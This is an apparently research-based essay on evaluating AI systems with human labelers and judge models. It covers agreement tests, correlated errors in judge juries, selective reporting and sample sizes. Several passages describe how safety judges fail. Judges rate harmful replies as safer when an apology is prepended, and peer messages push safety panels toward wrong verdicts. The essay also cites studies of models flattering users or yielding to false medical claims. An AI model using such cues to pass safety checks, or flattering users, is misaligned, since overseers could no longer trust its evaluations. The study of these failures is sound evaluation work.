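A judge model's kappa against majority labels depends on the size of the panel, so it cannot settle whether the model is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed comparing the model with individual labelers instead. Their test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

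1. Leave out one labeler. For each item, find the share of the remaining labelers who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person left out.
2. Count how often the model does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is.
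4. Repeat this for every labeler, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the model is closer to the other labelers on 15 of 100 items, the left-out person is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the model's rate is 80% and the person's is 85%. With an allowance of 0.2, the model has to beat 65%, and it does so by a statistically significant margin. An allowance of 0.1 raises the threshold to 75%, and 100 items are too few to show that the model beats it.

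Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because replacing an expert saves the most money. This gives the model the most leeway when it is compared with the best labelers. A safety team may want a smaller allowance, since the harm from missing a dangerous reply can far outweigh the savings on an expert's time. The recommendations are only rules of thumb, and the paper gives the harm from mistakes as one reason to choose a different value.

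Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models on ten datasets. Almost every model passed on four of the datasets, but with a plain prompt none passed on two others. In one dataset, four experts answered ten questions about the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people. GPT-4o passed on this dataset overall. When the researchers tested each question separately, every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other questions. A safety team should likewise test each type of harm separately, because a model could pass overall and still be a poor judge of self-harm.

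Lopsided labels can also distort the result. On one question about whether summaries were consistent with their sources, people gave the top score 89% of the time. A small model from Mistral did at least as well as a randomly chosen labeler 87% of the time, compared with about 45% for the other models. It was the only model that gave the top score nearly as often as people did. Calderon and colleagues suggest reweighting the items to correct for the imbalance.

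They also prove that, when labels are categories, the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority's answer. The test therefore suits teams that want a majority label, but it does not measure whether a judge can represent a minority's view.

### Testing without shared labelers

The alternative annotator test tracks each person's labels across many items, so it can't be used when each member of a large crowd labels only a few items or when the dataset doesn't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that ignores labelers' identities. The new test draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement, and repeats the process hundreds of times. The model passes if a fall in alpha larger than a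 set margin can be rejected at the 5% level.

With three labels per item, the margin is

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

so the model may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. In simulations, drawing more than three labels per item gave only modest gains, and about 100 items were often enough.

The test becomes more lenient as people disagree more, because the margin grows. Suppose the model uses each label as often as people do. Three labels form three pairs, and replacing one person's label with the model's changes two of them, so the new alpha is one-third of human alpha (the alpha among people) plus two-thirds of the model's alpha with people. Given unlimited items, the model will pass if its alpha with people is above human alpha − 0.15 × (1 − human alpha). That threshold is 0.77 when human alpha is 0.80, but only 0.08 when human alpha is 0.20.

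By the same calculation, a model that labels at random could pass if human alpha were below 0.13. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a random model began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. By contrast, Calderon and colleagues expect models to fail the original test when people disagree a lot, because inconsistent labels make it hard to establish whether the model or a person matches the group better.

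Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. This rose to 95 when each model used its best of up to five prompting methods, though trying several methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. No model passed with the standard prompt on a hate-speech dataset.

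One of the 20 datasets was DICES, the collection of chatbot conversations with over 100 safety ratings each. Human alpha there was 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend the test. Four models passed the pooled test with their best prompts. When the team ran the test separately within 13 demographic groups, only Google's Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, failed among Latinx labelers, which a developer who ran only the pooled test would have missed.

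Both tests measure whether one model can replace one person. A team that wants to replace the whole panel also has to know whether its models make different mistakes, because three models could each pass and still be wrong about the same replies.

### Nine judges and about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli measured how often judge models make the same mistakes. The panel had nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model labeled 1,000 items from each of three datasets, and every item already had labels from 100 people. In MNLI and SNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the task was to choose the better of two explanations for a pair of events. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of the 100 people.

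The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's does. Suppose each judge's errors have variance s², and the errors of any two judges have correlation φ. The average error of k judges then has variance s²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k, while the average error of n independent judges has variance s²/n. These are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

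A panel of nine judges is equivalent to nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated and to one vote if their errors are identical. On MNLI, the main dataset, the errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, a tenth judge would raise the total to 2.21, and no number of judges could raise it above 2.6.

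| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the nine-judge panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

To predict how accurate an independent panel would be, Kohli simulated votes from each judge's own pattern of errors at three levels of difficulty. The levels were based on how much people disagreed about an item, to account for some items being harder for everyone. Three levels are crude, but with ten, at least two-thirds of the shortfall remained in every dataset. The judges also shared errors on clear items. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes.

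The comparison with the best single judge slightly understates the panel's value, because nobody can identify the best judge without the correct answers. On MNLI, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so a team that picked one at random would expect to do 4.5 percentage points worse than the panel. A panel therefore gives some protection against choosing a poor judge. But a team with enough human labels to find the best judge could have done as well or better with that judge alone, using about a ninth as many calls.

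Choosing models from different developers helped less than supporters of juries would expect. The most correlated pair on MNLI was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94, while rewording the prompt made almost no difference. More elaborate ways of combining the votes, including the Dawid–Skene method, recovered little of the lost accuracy.

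### Checking the comparison with people

Kohli also reports that human panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, roughly twice as many as the models. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels per item at random from the pool of 100 and treating each set of draws as if it came from ten interchangeable people.

The comparison is therefore between ten simulated people and nine real models. The difference in size matters little, because by the same formula nine simulated people would be worth about 3.9 to 5.5 votes. The random draws matter more, because they break up each person's habits. Members of a real panel who trained together or share a background could make the same mistakes more often than simulated people whose labels are drawn from a large crowd.

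The definition of a correct answer also favours people. If most of the 100 people made the same mistake, their answer became the correct one, so they could never all be marked wrong on the same item, whereas all nine models were marked wrong on 51 of the MNLI items. The evidence that the models shared many errors is strong, but the claim that people are worth twice as many votes is much less certain.

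Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared panels with people without relying on a single correct answer. They measured how closely the split among a panel's votes matched the split among people, then calculated how many randomly drawn human labels would match that human split equally well. Their panel of 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, did as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human labels on the same three datasets. By Kohli's formula, the 32 models were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes, so more than tripling the panel's size had not helped.

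Language inference items are short and have two or three fixed answers, whereas a safety judge may have to apply a long rubric to a whole conversation. Depending on its quality, that rubric could remove some shared errors or create more. The figure of 2.18 describes one panel on one set of items, and therefore can't be assumed to hold for a safety jury.

The same study also had 32 models judge whether 1,000 online comments were toxic, a task closer to safety. Each comment had labels from at least 50 people. The panel reproduced the split among people about as well as 1.5 randomly drawn human labels would, and by Kohli's formula it was worth 1.7 votes. The researchers selected equal numbers of comments from five levels of toxicity, so the sample included far more contested cases than ordinary traffic would. Still, the result gives no reason to expect models to be more independent when they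 judge harm.

Choosing the members carefully did help. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with less accurate models whose errors were more distinctive. In all four datasets, some replacements made the panel more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains might be smaller on new ones.

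A team can calculate the effective number of votes for its own jury. Kohli's estimate settled after 200 to 300 items. The team would still need people to label those items, because the calculation requires correct answers.

### Juries as safety judges

Shared biases do the most damage when they favour one of the systems under test. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, looked for such biases in 11 judge models from 2023 and 2024. Their dataset had 2,303 pairs of replies to prompts about misinformation, child sexual abuse material, toxicity, sexually explicit content and self-harm. Three people had labeled the safer reply in each pair.

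In one test, the researchers copied a reply and added an apology for being unable to answer at the start, leaving the rest, including any harmful content, unchanged. A good judge should rate the two versions equally safe. GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the one with the apology, as did eight of the other ten models, most by a wide margin.

A more realistic test compared replies from two different systems. Adding the apology to all of one system's replies changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the replies changed it by up to 29. If a new model apologises more often than the old one, judges with this bias could rate it as safer even if its replies are just as harmful.

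Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then tried three juries. The best consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which the researchers selected because they agreed well with people, resisted misleading cues or had biases that might offset one another. This jury was much less sensitive to the cues than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the replies still affected it. Apologies may have affected it because Llama and Claude, a majority of the jury, both strongly preferred the reply with an apology when the replies were otherwise identical. Their preferences about order were opposite, so those were more likely to cancel out.

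The single judges agreed with the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs overall, with large differences between types of harm, but those with higher agreement were not reliably harder to mislead. If the safe replies in a test set usually contain apologies, a judge can match people's labels by looking for apologies. A team can check for this by adding an apology to a sample of harmful replies and seeing whether the jury's verdicts change. The models in this study are old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones, but the check is easy enough to repeat with every new jury.

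A jury can also fail because all its members see the same misleading message. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) had six open-weight models judge items from six datasets, first alone and then after seeing messages from six simulated peers. When the peers gave no verdict, the models wrongly flagged safe items 56.5% of the time on average. When the peers all gave the wrong verdict, the rate rose to 87.5%, and the panel's majority vote was wrong on every safe item. Voting amplified the error because most of the judges were making the same mistake.

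The models followed the peers toward "unsafe" about 75% of the time but toward "safe" only about 17% of the time, so false alarms rose sharply while the rate of missed harmful items changed little. Six peers unanimously giving the wrong answer is an extreme case, and results varied widely among the proprietary models that Hu and Qu also tried. The experiment is most relevant to juries whose members discuss a case or read one another's verdicts before voting. Keeping the verdicts separate, as in a human panel, prevents this influence, but it does not help if the text under review contains a claim that other reviewers have found it unsafe.

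### Dividing the work between models and people

Adjudication can reduce human labeling here too, if people label only the items on which the jury disagrees. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items. They were right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest, so disagreement was a useful sign that an item needed review. But people would still have had to label 681 items, and 29 wrong answers would have passed without review. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimous and wrong.

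As with human labelers, the team should check a random sample of the unanimous items. If 9% of those labels are wrong, a sample of 100 should contain about nine errors, and reading them could reveal a shared habit such as trusting apologies.

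## Whether evaluation by a single labeler inflates gains

Critics of single-labeler evaluation often say that it makes new systems look better than they are. A labeler's random mistakes make a measured gain smaller, so if single-labeler studies do exaggerate gains, there must be another cause.

### Random mistakes shrink a gain

Suppose a labeler marks each reply good or bad. The labeler's sensitivity is the share of good replies they mark good, and their specificity is the share of bad replies they mark bad. If a fraction p of a system's replies are truly good, the share the labeler marks good is

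measured rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term covers good replies that the labeler recognises, and the second covers bad replies that get through by mistake. Rearranging gives

measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p + (1 − specificity)

If the labeler makes mistakes at the same rates on two systems, the last term is the same for both and drops out of the difference:

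measured gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

Suppose 70% of a new system's replies are good, compared with 50% of the old one's, and the labeler has sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. The labeler will pass 62% of the new system's replies and 50% of the old one's, so the measured gap is 12 points instead of the true 20. In general, the true gap is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which equals Dorner and Hardt's factor of 2q − 1 when sensitivity and specificity are both q.

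Majority votes of three such labelers would measure a gap of 15.8 points. If random mistakes were the only problem, replacing single labelers with panels would therefore make published gains larger.

The shrinkage is especially misleading when a safety team reports a relative change in something rare. Suppose a new model halves the rate of unsafe replies from 2% to 1%. A labeler who is right 80% of the time on both safe and unsafe replies will flag 21.2% of the old model's replies and 20.6% of the new one's, because nearly all the flags are false alarms. The flagged rate falls by only 3%, even though the true rate has halved. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on AI models for drug discovery, derives the same formula and warns that low specificity dilutes ratios most when the true rates are small.

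### Mistakes that favour one system

The calculation fails if the labeler makes different mistakes on the two systems. Suppose half of each system's replies are good. The labeler passes 80% of the old system's good replies and 20% of its bad ones, but 90% of the new system's good replies and 30% of its bad ones. The old system's pass rate is then 50% and the new one's is 60%, a 10-point gain even though the two are equally good. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on using AI-generated labels in statistical studies, calls such errors selective and contrasts them with the coin-flip errors that classical formulas assume.

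A judge model's errors can depend on which model it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judge models mark two other models' answers to exam questions with known solutions. He measured each judge's accuracy with Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1). On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. On mathematics questions, where J differed less, the two models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, but the same judge's raw labels showed a gap of 4.6 points in the opposite direction.

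If the error rates are known, a team can correct a measured gap by dividing it by J, which turns the 12 points in the earlier example back into 20. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction for judge models, using a set of human labels to estimate the error rates. But when Fiedler estimated a judge's error rates on one model and applied them to both, one of the corrected comparisons favoured the worse model with high confidence. Checking that J is similar for both systems helps but does not rule out selective errors. In the example of the 10-point gain that wasn't real, J is 0.6 for both systems, but the labeler is more lenient toward the new one.

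### Knowing which system is which

People may be more lenient toward a system if they know it is new and expect it to be better. A developer who labels the output of their own method knows which system is new and has a reason to hope it does better. The effect would be strongest on borderline replies, where either label is easy to justify. If a tenth of each system's replies are borderline, and the developer passes the new system's and fails the old one's, this adds 10 percentage points to the new system's lead in pass rate.

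The best evidence on this comes from medicine, where researchers have compared assessors who knew which treatment a patient received with assessors who did not. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined three studies that made this comparison within the same trial, covering 83 trials in total. Assessors who knew the treatment reported odds ratios 14% more favourable to it, with a confidence interval from 8% to 19%. If blinded assessors found that a treatment cut the rate of bad outcomes from 40% to 30%, assessors with a bias of that size would report a cut to about 27%.

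The size of the effect probably depends on how much judgment the outcome requires. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports almost no average effect when objective and subjective outcomes are combined, but a 36% exaggeration of the odds ratio in one study of subjective yes-or-no outcomes. Deciding whether a chatbot's reply is helpful or harmful is more like assessing a subjective outcome than reading a blood test. None of this research involved AI systems, so it is better evidence for the direction of the bias in AI evaluation than for its size.

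Hiding the systems' names may not be enough to blind a labeler. A labeler who has spent months reading a system's output may recognise its style, and a system that cites documents is easy to tell apart from one that doesn't. Asking labelers to guess which system wrote each reply would show how well the blinding worked.

### Tuning a system to one person's taste

A labeler who doesn't know which system is which can still favour the new one if its developers built it to suit that labeler. Suppose a team writes ten versions of a prompt that are equally good on average across labelers, but one labeler's pass rates for them vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the team keeps the version that labeler passes most often, its pass rate will be about 7.7 points above the ten versions' average with that labeler, but no better than average with other labelers.

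Testing the chosen version on new items does not remove this advantage, because the labeler's taste stays the same. The test also needs a new labeler. If a team follows Husain's single-expert workflow and advertises the rise in its expert's pass rate, part of that rise may reflect how well the team has learned the expert's preferences. A rubric can also inflate the gain if its author wrote it while reading the new system's replies and rewarded the features they liked.

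Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, used separate judge models to avoid this problem. The study tested ways of rewriting climate messages so that versions aimed at different audiences, such as men and women, would differ less in tone. One model chose which rewrites to accept, and a different one scored the results. Islam points out that some improvement would have been guaranteed if the same judge had done both. With a separate judge, the simplest rewriting method showed a statistically significant improvement on three of four measures.

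Islam also asked one person to rate 160 pairs of messages and hid eight repeated pairs among them. Across nine questions about each repeated pair, the person's second rating matched the first 54.2% of the time and was within one point of it 86.1% of the time. The two ratings differed by 0.60 points on average, while the improvements Islam was studying were about 0.01 to 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

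Islam declined to base any main claim on this person's ratings. Eight repeats are too few to estimate consistency precisely, but they revealed a problem that a single pass would not have shown. Random changes of mind would tend to hide a difference between methods, so the inconsistency is not evidence of inflation. The ratings could not have measured the methods' effects anyway, because the person saw different pairs for each method.

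### Leaving the labeler out of the standard error

A single labeler may prefer one system for reasons unrelated to its developers. The variance formula for a measured difference includes a labeler-by-system term to allow for this, but many analyses leave it out. In the earlier example of one person labeling 300 items, the standard error was 4.2 points without the term and 9.0 with it. A measured gain of 10 points is therefore 2.4 standard errors from zero without the term (p of about 0.02) and 1.1 with it (p of about 0.27).

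A single-labeler study cannot estimate the missing term from its own data, because the labeler's preference affects every comparison. The analyst has to take an estimate from other studies or recruit more labelers.

Repeated prompts cause a similar error. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited how far Google's Gemini models flatter users or agree with their mistakes. Its 8,830 responses came from only 350 prompts, and responses to the same prompt tended to get similar scores. Keough calculated that the responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, so the published standard errors were about 2.3 times too small. He could calculate this because the audit had many prompts. The main differences between model generations remained significant after he allowed for the repetition.

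A standard error that is too small does not raise the average estimate, because across many studies with different labelers, chance preferences would favour the old system about as often as the new one. But it makes those preferences look like firm findings, and if researchers publish only the findings that favour their new system, the published average is too high.

### Reporting only the significant results

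Pitre and colleagues define publication bias as the tendency for significant or positive results to be published more often, sooner or more prominently than others. Suppose many teams test systems whose true gain is 5 points, each with one labeler and an assumed standard error of 4.2. A gain is significant only if the estimate is above 8.2 points, which is 1.96 times the standard error. If the teams publish only significant gains, every published estimate will be at least 60% too large.

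The next table gives the average exaggeration, using the standard deviations from the earlier example and a true gain of 5 points throughout.

| Design and analysis, 300 labels | Smallest significant gain | Studies that find one | Average significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labeler, labeler term omitted | 8.2 points | 36% | 14.3 points |
| One labeler, labeler term included | 17.7 points | 8% | 21.8 points |
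| 30 labelers share the items, labeler term included | 8.6 points | 20% | 11.1 points |

With one labeler and the usual analysis, the average published gain is nearly three times the true gain. About 7% of these studies would find the new system significantly worse, and those results would be the least likely to be published.

Correcting the standard error reduces the share of studies with significant results from 36% to 8%. But the average estimated gain among those studies is even larger, because an estimate now has to be larger to be significant. Using 30 labelers reduces the exaggeration without eliminating it, since a study of 300 items is too small to detect a 5-point gain reliably. Selective reporting would exaggerate gains even if labelers agreed perfectly. Relying on a single labeler increases the exaggeration because the estimates vary more and selective reporting favors the high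 ones.

Selection can also happen within a study, when researchers try several labelers, scoring rules or ways of combining votes and emphasise the most favourable result. An early version of Keough's audit reported a kappa of 0.71 among three human raters. Keough later withdrew the figure because he could not reproduce it. It appeared to come from 18 responses, rated by the three people left after he excluded a fourth who agreed with nobody.

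### ClinicalBench

In *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026), three physicians compared the same two systems and reached very different results. One system, built by emergency physician Alex Stinard, retrieves facts from a patient's hospital records before a language model answers a question about the patient. The other was the same language model without the records. The physicians rated both systems' answers to 50 questions, with the systems' names hidden. The raters were Stinard himself, a senior physician who had a prior relationship with him, and a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) who did not.

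| Labeler | Correct without records | Correct with the new system | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stinard | 28% | 64% | 36 points | 0.0003 |
| Senior outside physician | 24% | 54% | 30 points | 0.0007 |
| Outside resident | 64% | 66% | 2 points | 1.0 |
| Majority of the three | 40% | 64% | 24 points | 0.0075 |

A study that used only Stinard's ratings would have reported a gain 50% larger than the majority's, while one that used only the resident's would have found almost no gain. The three gains have a standard deviation of 18 points, more than twice the 8 points assumed in the worked example. Part of this spread is noise, and three people are too few for a precise estimate, but it suggests that the labeler term can be large.

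Stinard's involvement as author explains little of this spread. His estimate was only 6 points, or three questions out of 50, above the other senior physician's. The resident differed mainly in being more lenient, passing 65 of the 100 answers, compared with 46 for Stinard and 39 for the other senior physician. The resident also used the "partially correct" rating much less often, so many borderline answers counted as correct for both systems.

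The shrinkage formula helps explain why a lenient labeler can measure a smaller gain. Suppose the senior outside physician's ratings are the true ones. The published totals then imply that, among answers given without the records, the resident passed all 12 good ones and 20 of the 38 bad ones. Among the new system's answers, the resident passed 23 of the 27 good ones and 10 of the 23 bad ones. Sensitivity + specificity − 1 is therefore 0.47 for the system without records and 0.42 for the new one, which would shrink a 30-point gain to about 13. The rest of the fall to 2 points occurs because the resident was more forgiving of bad answers given without the records and stricter about good answers from the new system. The resident may have been right, in which case the two senior physicians were too strict. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gain the resident measured runs from −17 to 21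 points, so the resident's ratings do not rule out a substantial gain.

Stinard also analysed the ratings without his own. If an answer counts as correct only when both outsiders say so, the gain is 22 points, with a p-value of 0.0192. If one outsider's approval is enough, the gain is 10 points. Stinard gives no p-value for that result, but it could not have been significant at the 5% level. A 10-point gain on 50 questions means that the new system got five more right than the old one. Even if the new system also got right every question the old one did, the test Stinard used would give a p-value of 0.0625.

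The author-excluded result therefore depends on how the two outsiders' ratings are combined. Stinard made the 22-point analysis the study's main result after seeing the data, when an outside reviewer objected to his multiple roles. He discloses this clearly, and the change lowered the headline figure from the 39.5 points produced by an automated keyword scorer. The scoring rule also matters, since the three-person majority's gain falls to 12 points (p = 0.18) when partly correct answers count as correct.

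Stinard may have recognised his own system even with the names hidden, since one system had the patient's records and the other didn't. He had also built the benchmark and founded a company that is exploring uses of the technology. Any of these could have influenced his ratings, but the study gives no way to separate their effects from an honest difference of opinion. The study shows that a result can depend heavily on who does the labeling, but not that single labelers overstate gains on average.

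### Two studies that checked judge models

Single-labeler evaluation could also exaggerate how well a judge model agrees with people. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to decide whether a later paper had carried out a research idea that another model had predicted, and they checked the judge twice.

In the first check, one expert labeled 80 pairs of ideas and papers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The expert then read the judge's verdicts and reasons and reconsidered the pairs on which they disagreed. After this step, the expert agreed with 36 of the judge's 40 matches (90%).

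In the second check, eight people labeled 340 pairs without seeing the judge's output. They confirmed 45.6% of the judge's matches. The judge found only 4.3% of the matches that people saw (confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). Agreement among the labelers was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.135.

Adding labelers per item can't explain much of the fall from 90% to 45.6%. The second check had only 400 labels for its 340 pairs, and just 30 core pairs had two or more labelers, so most pairs still had a single label. Hiding the judge's reasoning from the labelers is a more likely cause. But the second check also used a different sample and weighted the results to represent all the pairs, and its labelers worked from brief instructions, while the judge had a detailed rubric with examples. The eight labelers were authors and members of their research group.

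The low figure for missed matches is less of a change than it seems. In the first check, the expert found matches in 6 of the 40 pairs that the judge had rejected. Because the judge rejected about 98% of all pairs, that rate would imply a very large number of missed matches in the full collection. Weighting the first expert's labels to account for this suggests that the judge found only about 7% to 11% of all matches, although this estimate rests on six pairs.

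The 45.6% isn't a reliable measure of the judge's true accuracy either. With agreement this low, many of the human labels must be wrong or depend on how each person read the task, and random mistakes in the labels would lower even a good judge's score. Li and colleagues no longer cite the 90% as evidence of the judge's accuracy, and they say neither check can calibrate their current results, which come from a later experiment.

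Using several labelers does little to prevent inflated gains if they all have ties to the researcher. Keough checked his judge model against five people, including himself and three relatives. They did not know which model had written each response, but they knew what the study was trying to show. On 73 responses, the kappa between the judge and the panel's consensus was 0.78, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.00.

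The interval is wide because the panel considered only nine of the 73 responses sycophantic. The judge flagged six of these and none of the others. If the panel was right, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.67 and a specificity of 1. Despite its good kappa, it would then understate a true difference in how often two models are sycophantic by about a third.

The panel's raters also agreed with each other less than its consensus suggests. Mean kappa between pairs of raters was 0.52 for whether a response was sycophantic, and only 0.21 for how sycophantic it was on a five-point scale. Keough fairly describes the panel as a consistency check, not as independent evidence. Without an independent panel for comparison, nobody can tell whether the family ties raised the judge's kappa, lowered it or made no difference.

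### Measuring the inflation directly

These cases are not enough to estimate the typical inflation in AI evaluation, so any figure quoted for it is a guess. ClinicalBench compares labelers on only one pair of systems, the forecasting study changed several things at once, and the sycophancy audit has no independent comparison. Researchers also tend to write about labeling when they find a problem with it, so a collection of such cases would probably exaggerate how common the problems are. There are still good reasons to expect some inflation in studies whose developers label their own systems and publish only successes.

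Researchers could measure any inflation by rescoring a set of published single-labeler comparisons, chosen without regard to the size of their gains. A panel with similar expertise and no ties to the developers would score the same outputs as the original labelers, using the same rubric, with the systems' names hidden and the outputs in random order. The inflation in each study would be the gain found by the original labeler minus the gain found by the panel.

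The panel's gain should be the average of its members' individual gains, not the gain by majority vote. Voting removes random mistakes, which enlarges a true gap, as in the example where it rose from 12 points to 15.8. Comparing one labeler's gain with the gain by majority vote could therefore hide real inflation.

The original labelers should also score the outputs again with the system names hidden. If the gains they measure shrink, knowing which system was which probably contributed to the original gains. If the gains are still larger than the panel's on average, the systems may have been tuned to the original labelers' tastes. Labelers may remember the outputs or recognise a system's style, so the researchers should repeat the comparison with fresh replies from the same systems. This would also show how much of each published gain came from a lucky set of items.

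The number of studies matters more than the number of items in each. Under the worked example's assumptions, with 300 items per study and ten panel members who each label every item, the difference between one labeler's gain and the panel's would have a standard deviation of about 9 points even with no average inflation. Detecting an average inflation of 5 points with 80% power would take about 27 studies, and detecting 3 points would take about 73. Pitre and colleagues combined medical comparisons from 83 trials, so an experiment of this size is realistic.

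Published studies alone could not reveal the full effect of selective reporting, because the unsuccessful comparisons would be missing. Researchers could estimate this effect by following a group of evaluations from the planning stage and recording every result, published or not.

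## How many items and labelers a safety evaluation needs

The number of labels a safety evaluation needs depends on what the team wants to estimate. A few hundred items can show how well two labelers agree, but showing that a rare harm has become rarer can take tens of thousands. The goal also determines whether adding items, labels per item, or labelers would improve the estimate most.

### Estimating agreement

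For two labelers, the approximate standard error of kappa is

standard error = √(p_o(1 − p_o)/N) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa's standard error can be estimated as the ordinary standard error of the percentage agreement divided by 1 − p_e, where p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The division makes the error larger because kappa stretches the range between chance and perfect agreement to run from 0 to 1. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

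The balanced and rare-label sets of chatbot replies both had 80% agreement, but chance agreement was 0.50 in the balanced set and 0.745 in the rare-label set, where 15% of labels are "unsafe". With N items, the standard error is therefore 0.80/√N for the balanced set and 1.57/√N for the rare-label set.

| Width of the interval | Balanced labels | 15% unsafe, approximate formula | 15% unsafe, full formula |
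|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.15 | 110 items | 420 items | 260 items |
| ±0.10 | 250 items | 950 items | 590 items |
| ±0.05 | 980 items | 3,800 items | 2,400 items |

The last column uses the full large-sample formula. The approximation treats p_e as known, but a team has to estimate it from the same labels as observed agreement. If a sample happens to contain more unsafe replies than usual, observed and chance agreement both tend to fall, so the errors partly cancel. The two formulas agree when labels are balanced, but the approximation overstates the uncertainty when one label is rare. This is reasonable for planning, because the team has to guess how rare that label will be.

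The approximation closely matches a published interval. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two experts judged whether AI agents operating a phone had acted safely, acted unsafely or done nothing useful. The experts agreed on 86.1% of 158 outputs, with a kappa of 0.781. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.37, and the formula gives an interval from 0.70 to 0.87. The paper's own interval, computed by resampling the data, is 0.685 to 0.866. For another 40 outputs, chosen as borderline cases, the paper's interval runs from 0.57 to 0.91, or from "moderate" to "almost perfect" agreement.

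Comparing two kappas takes many more items. Suppose a team wants to know whether a new rubric has raised kappa from 0.60 to 0.70, and tests each rubric on its own sample of balanced replies. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of items per rubric is

N = 7.85 × (V₁ + V₂) / (difference in kappa)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² and each V is the squared standard error multiplied by N. Here V is 0.64 for the old rubric and 0.51 for the new one, so N is 7.85 × 1.15/0.01, or about 900. The team would need 1,800 items and 3,600 labels.

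Pairing can greatly reduce the number of replies needed. If a team compares two judge models against the same human labels on the same replies, both judges will tend to make errors on the same difficult replies. The effect of that shared difficulty cancels when one kappa is subtracted from the other. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, about 450 replies in total would be enough. Pairing is harder when comparing two rubrics, because labelers who see a reply twice may remember their first answer.

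These calculations assume that the items are independent. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of language models that yield to users' mistaken medical claims, used 480 items to check a judge model, but they came from only ten medical questions. Agreement on one item says something about agreement on the other 47 with the same question. The study's power analysis therefore divided the number of items by a design effect:

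design effect = 1 + (items per question − 1) × correlation within a question

Even a correlation of 0.05 would give a design effect of 3.35, so the 480 items would provide only as much information as 143 independent ones. Using more questions with fewer items each would lower the design effect.

The same analysis assumed that having two people label every item would reduce the variance of the average judge–human kappa by only a quarter, because the two people's results would be correlated. Doubling the labels would therefore reduce the variance only as much as adding a third more items.

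### Bounding the rate of a rare harm

If a system gives no unsafe replies in 300 trials, its true rate of unsafe replies could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. In general, zero failures in N trials puts a 95% upper bound of about 3/N on the rate. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes about 30,000.

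The trials have to be independent. Three hundred replies could come from 30 prompts run ten times each. If the system always fails or always succeeds on a given prompt, the sample is effectively 30 trials and the bound is close to 10%. The labelers also have to notice the failures. If they catch only 40% of subtle medical errors, the bound on such errors rises from 1% to 2.5%.

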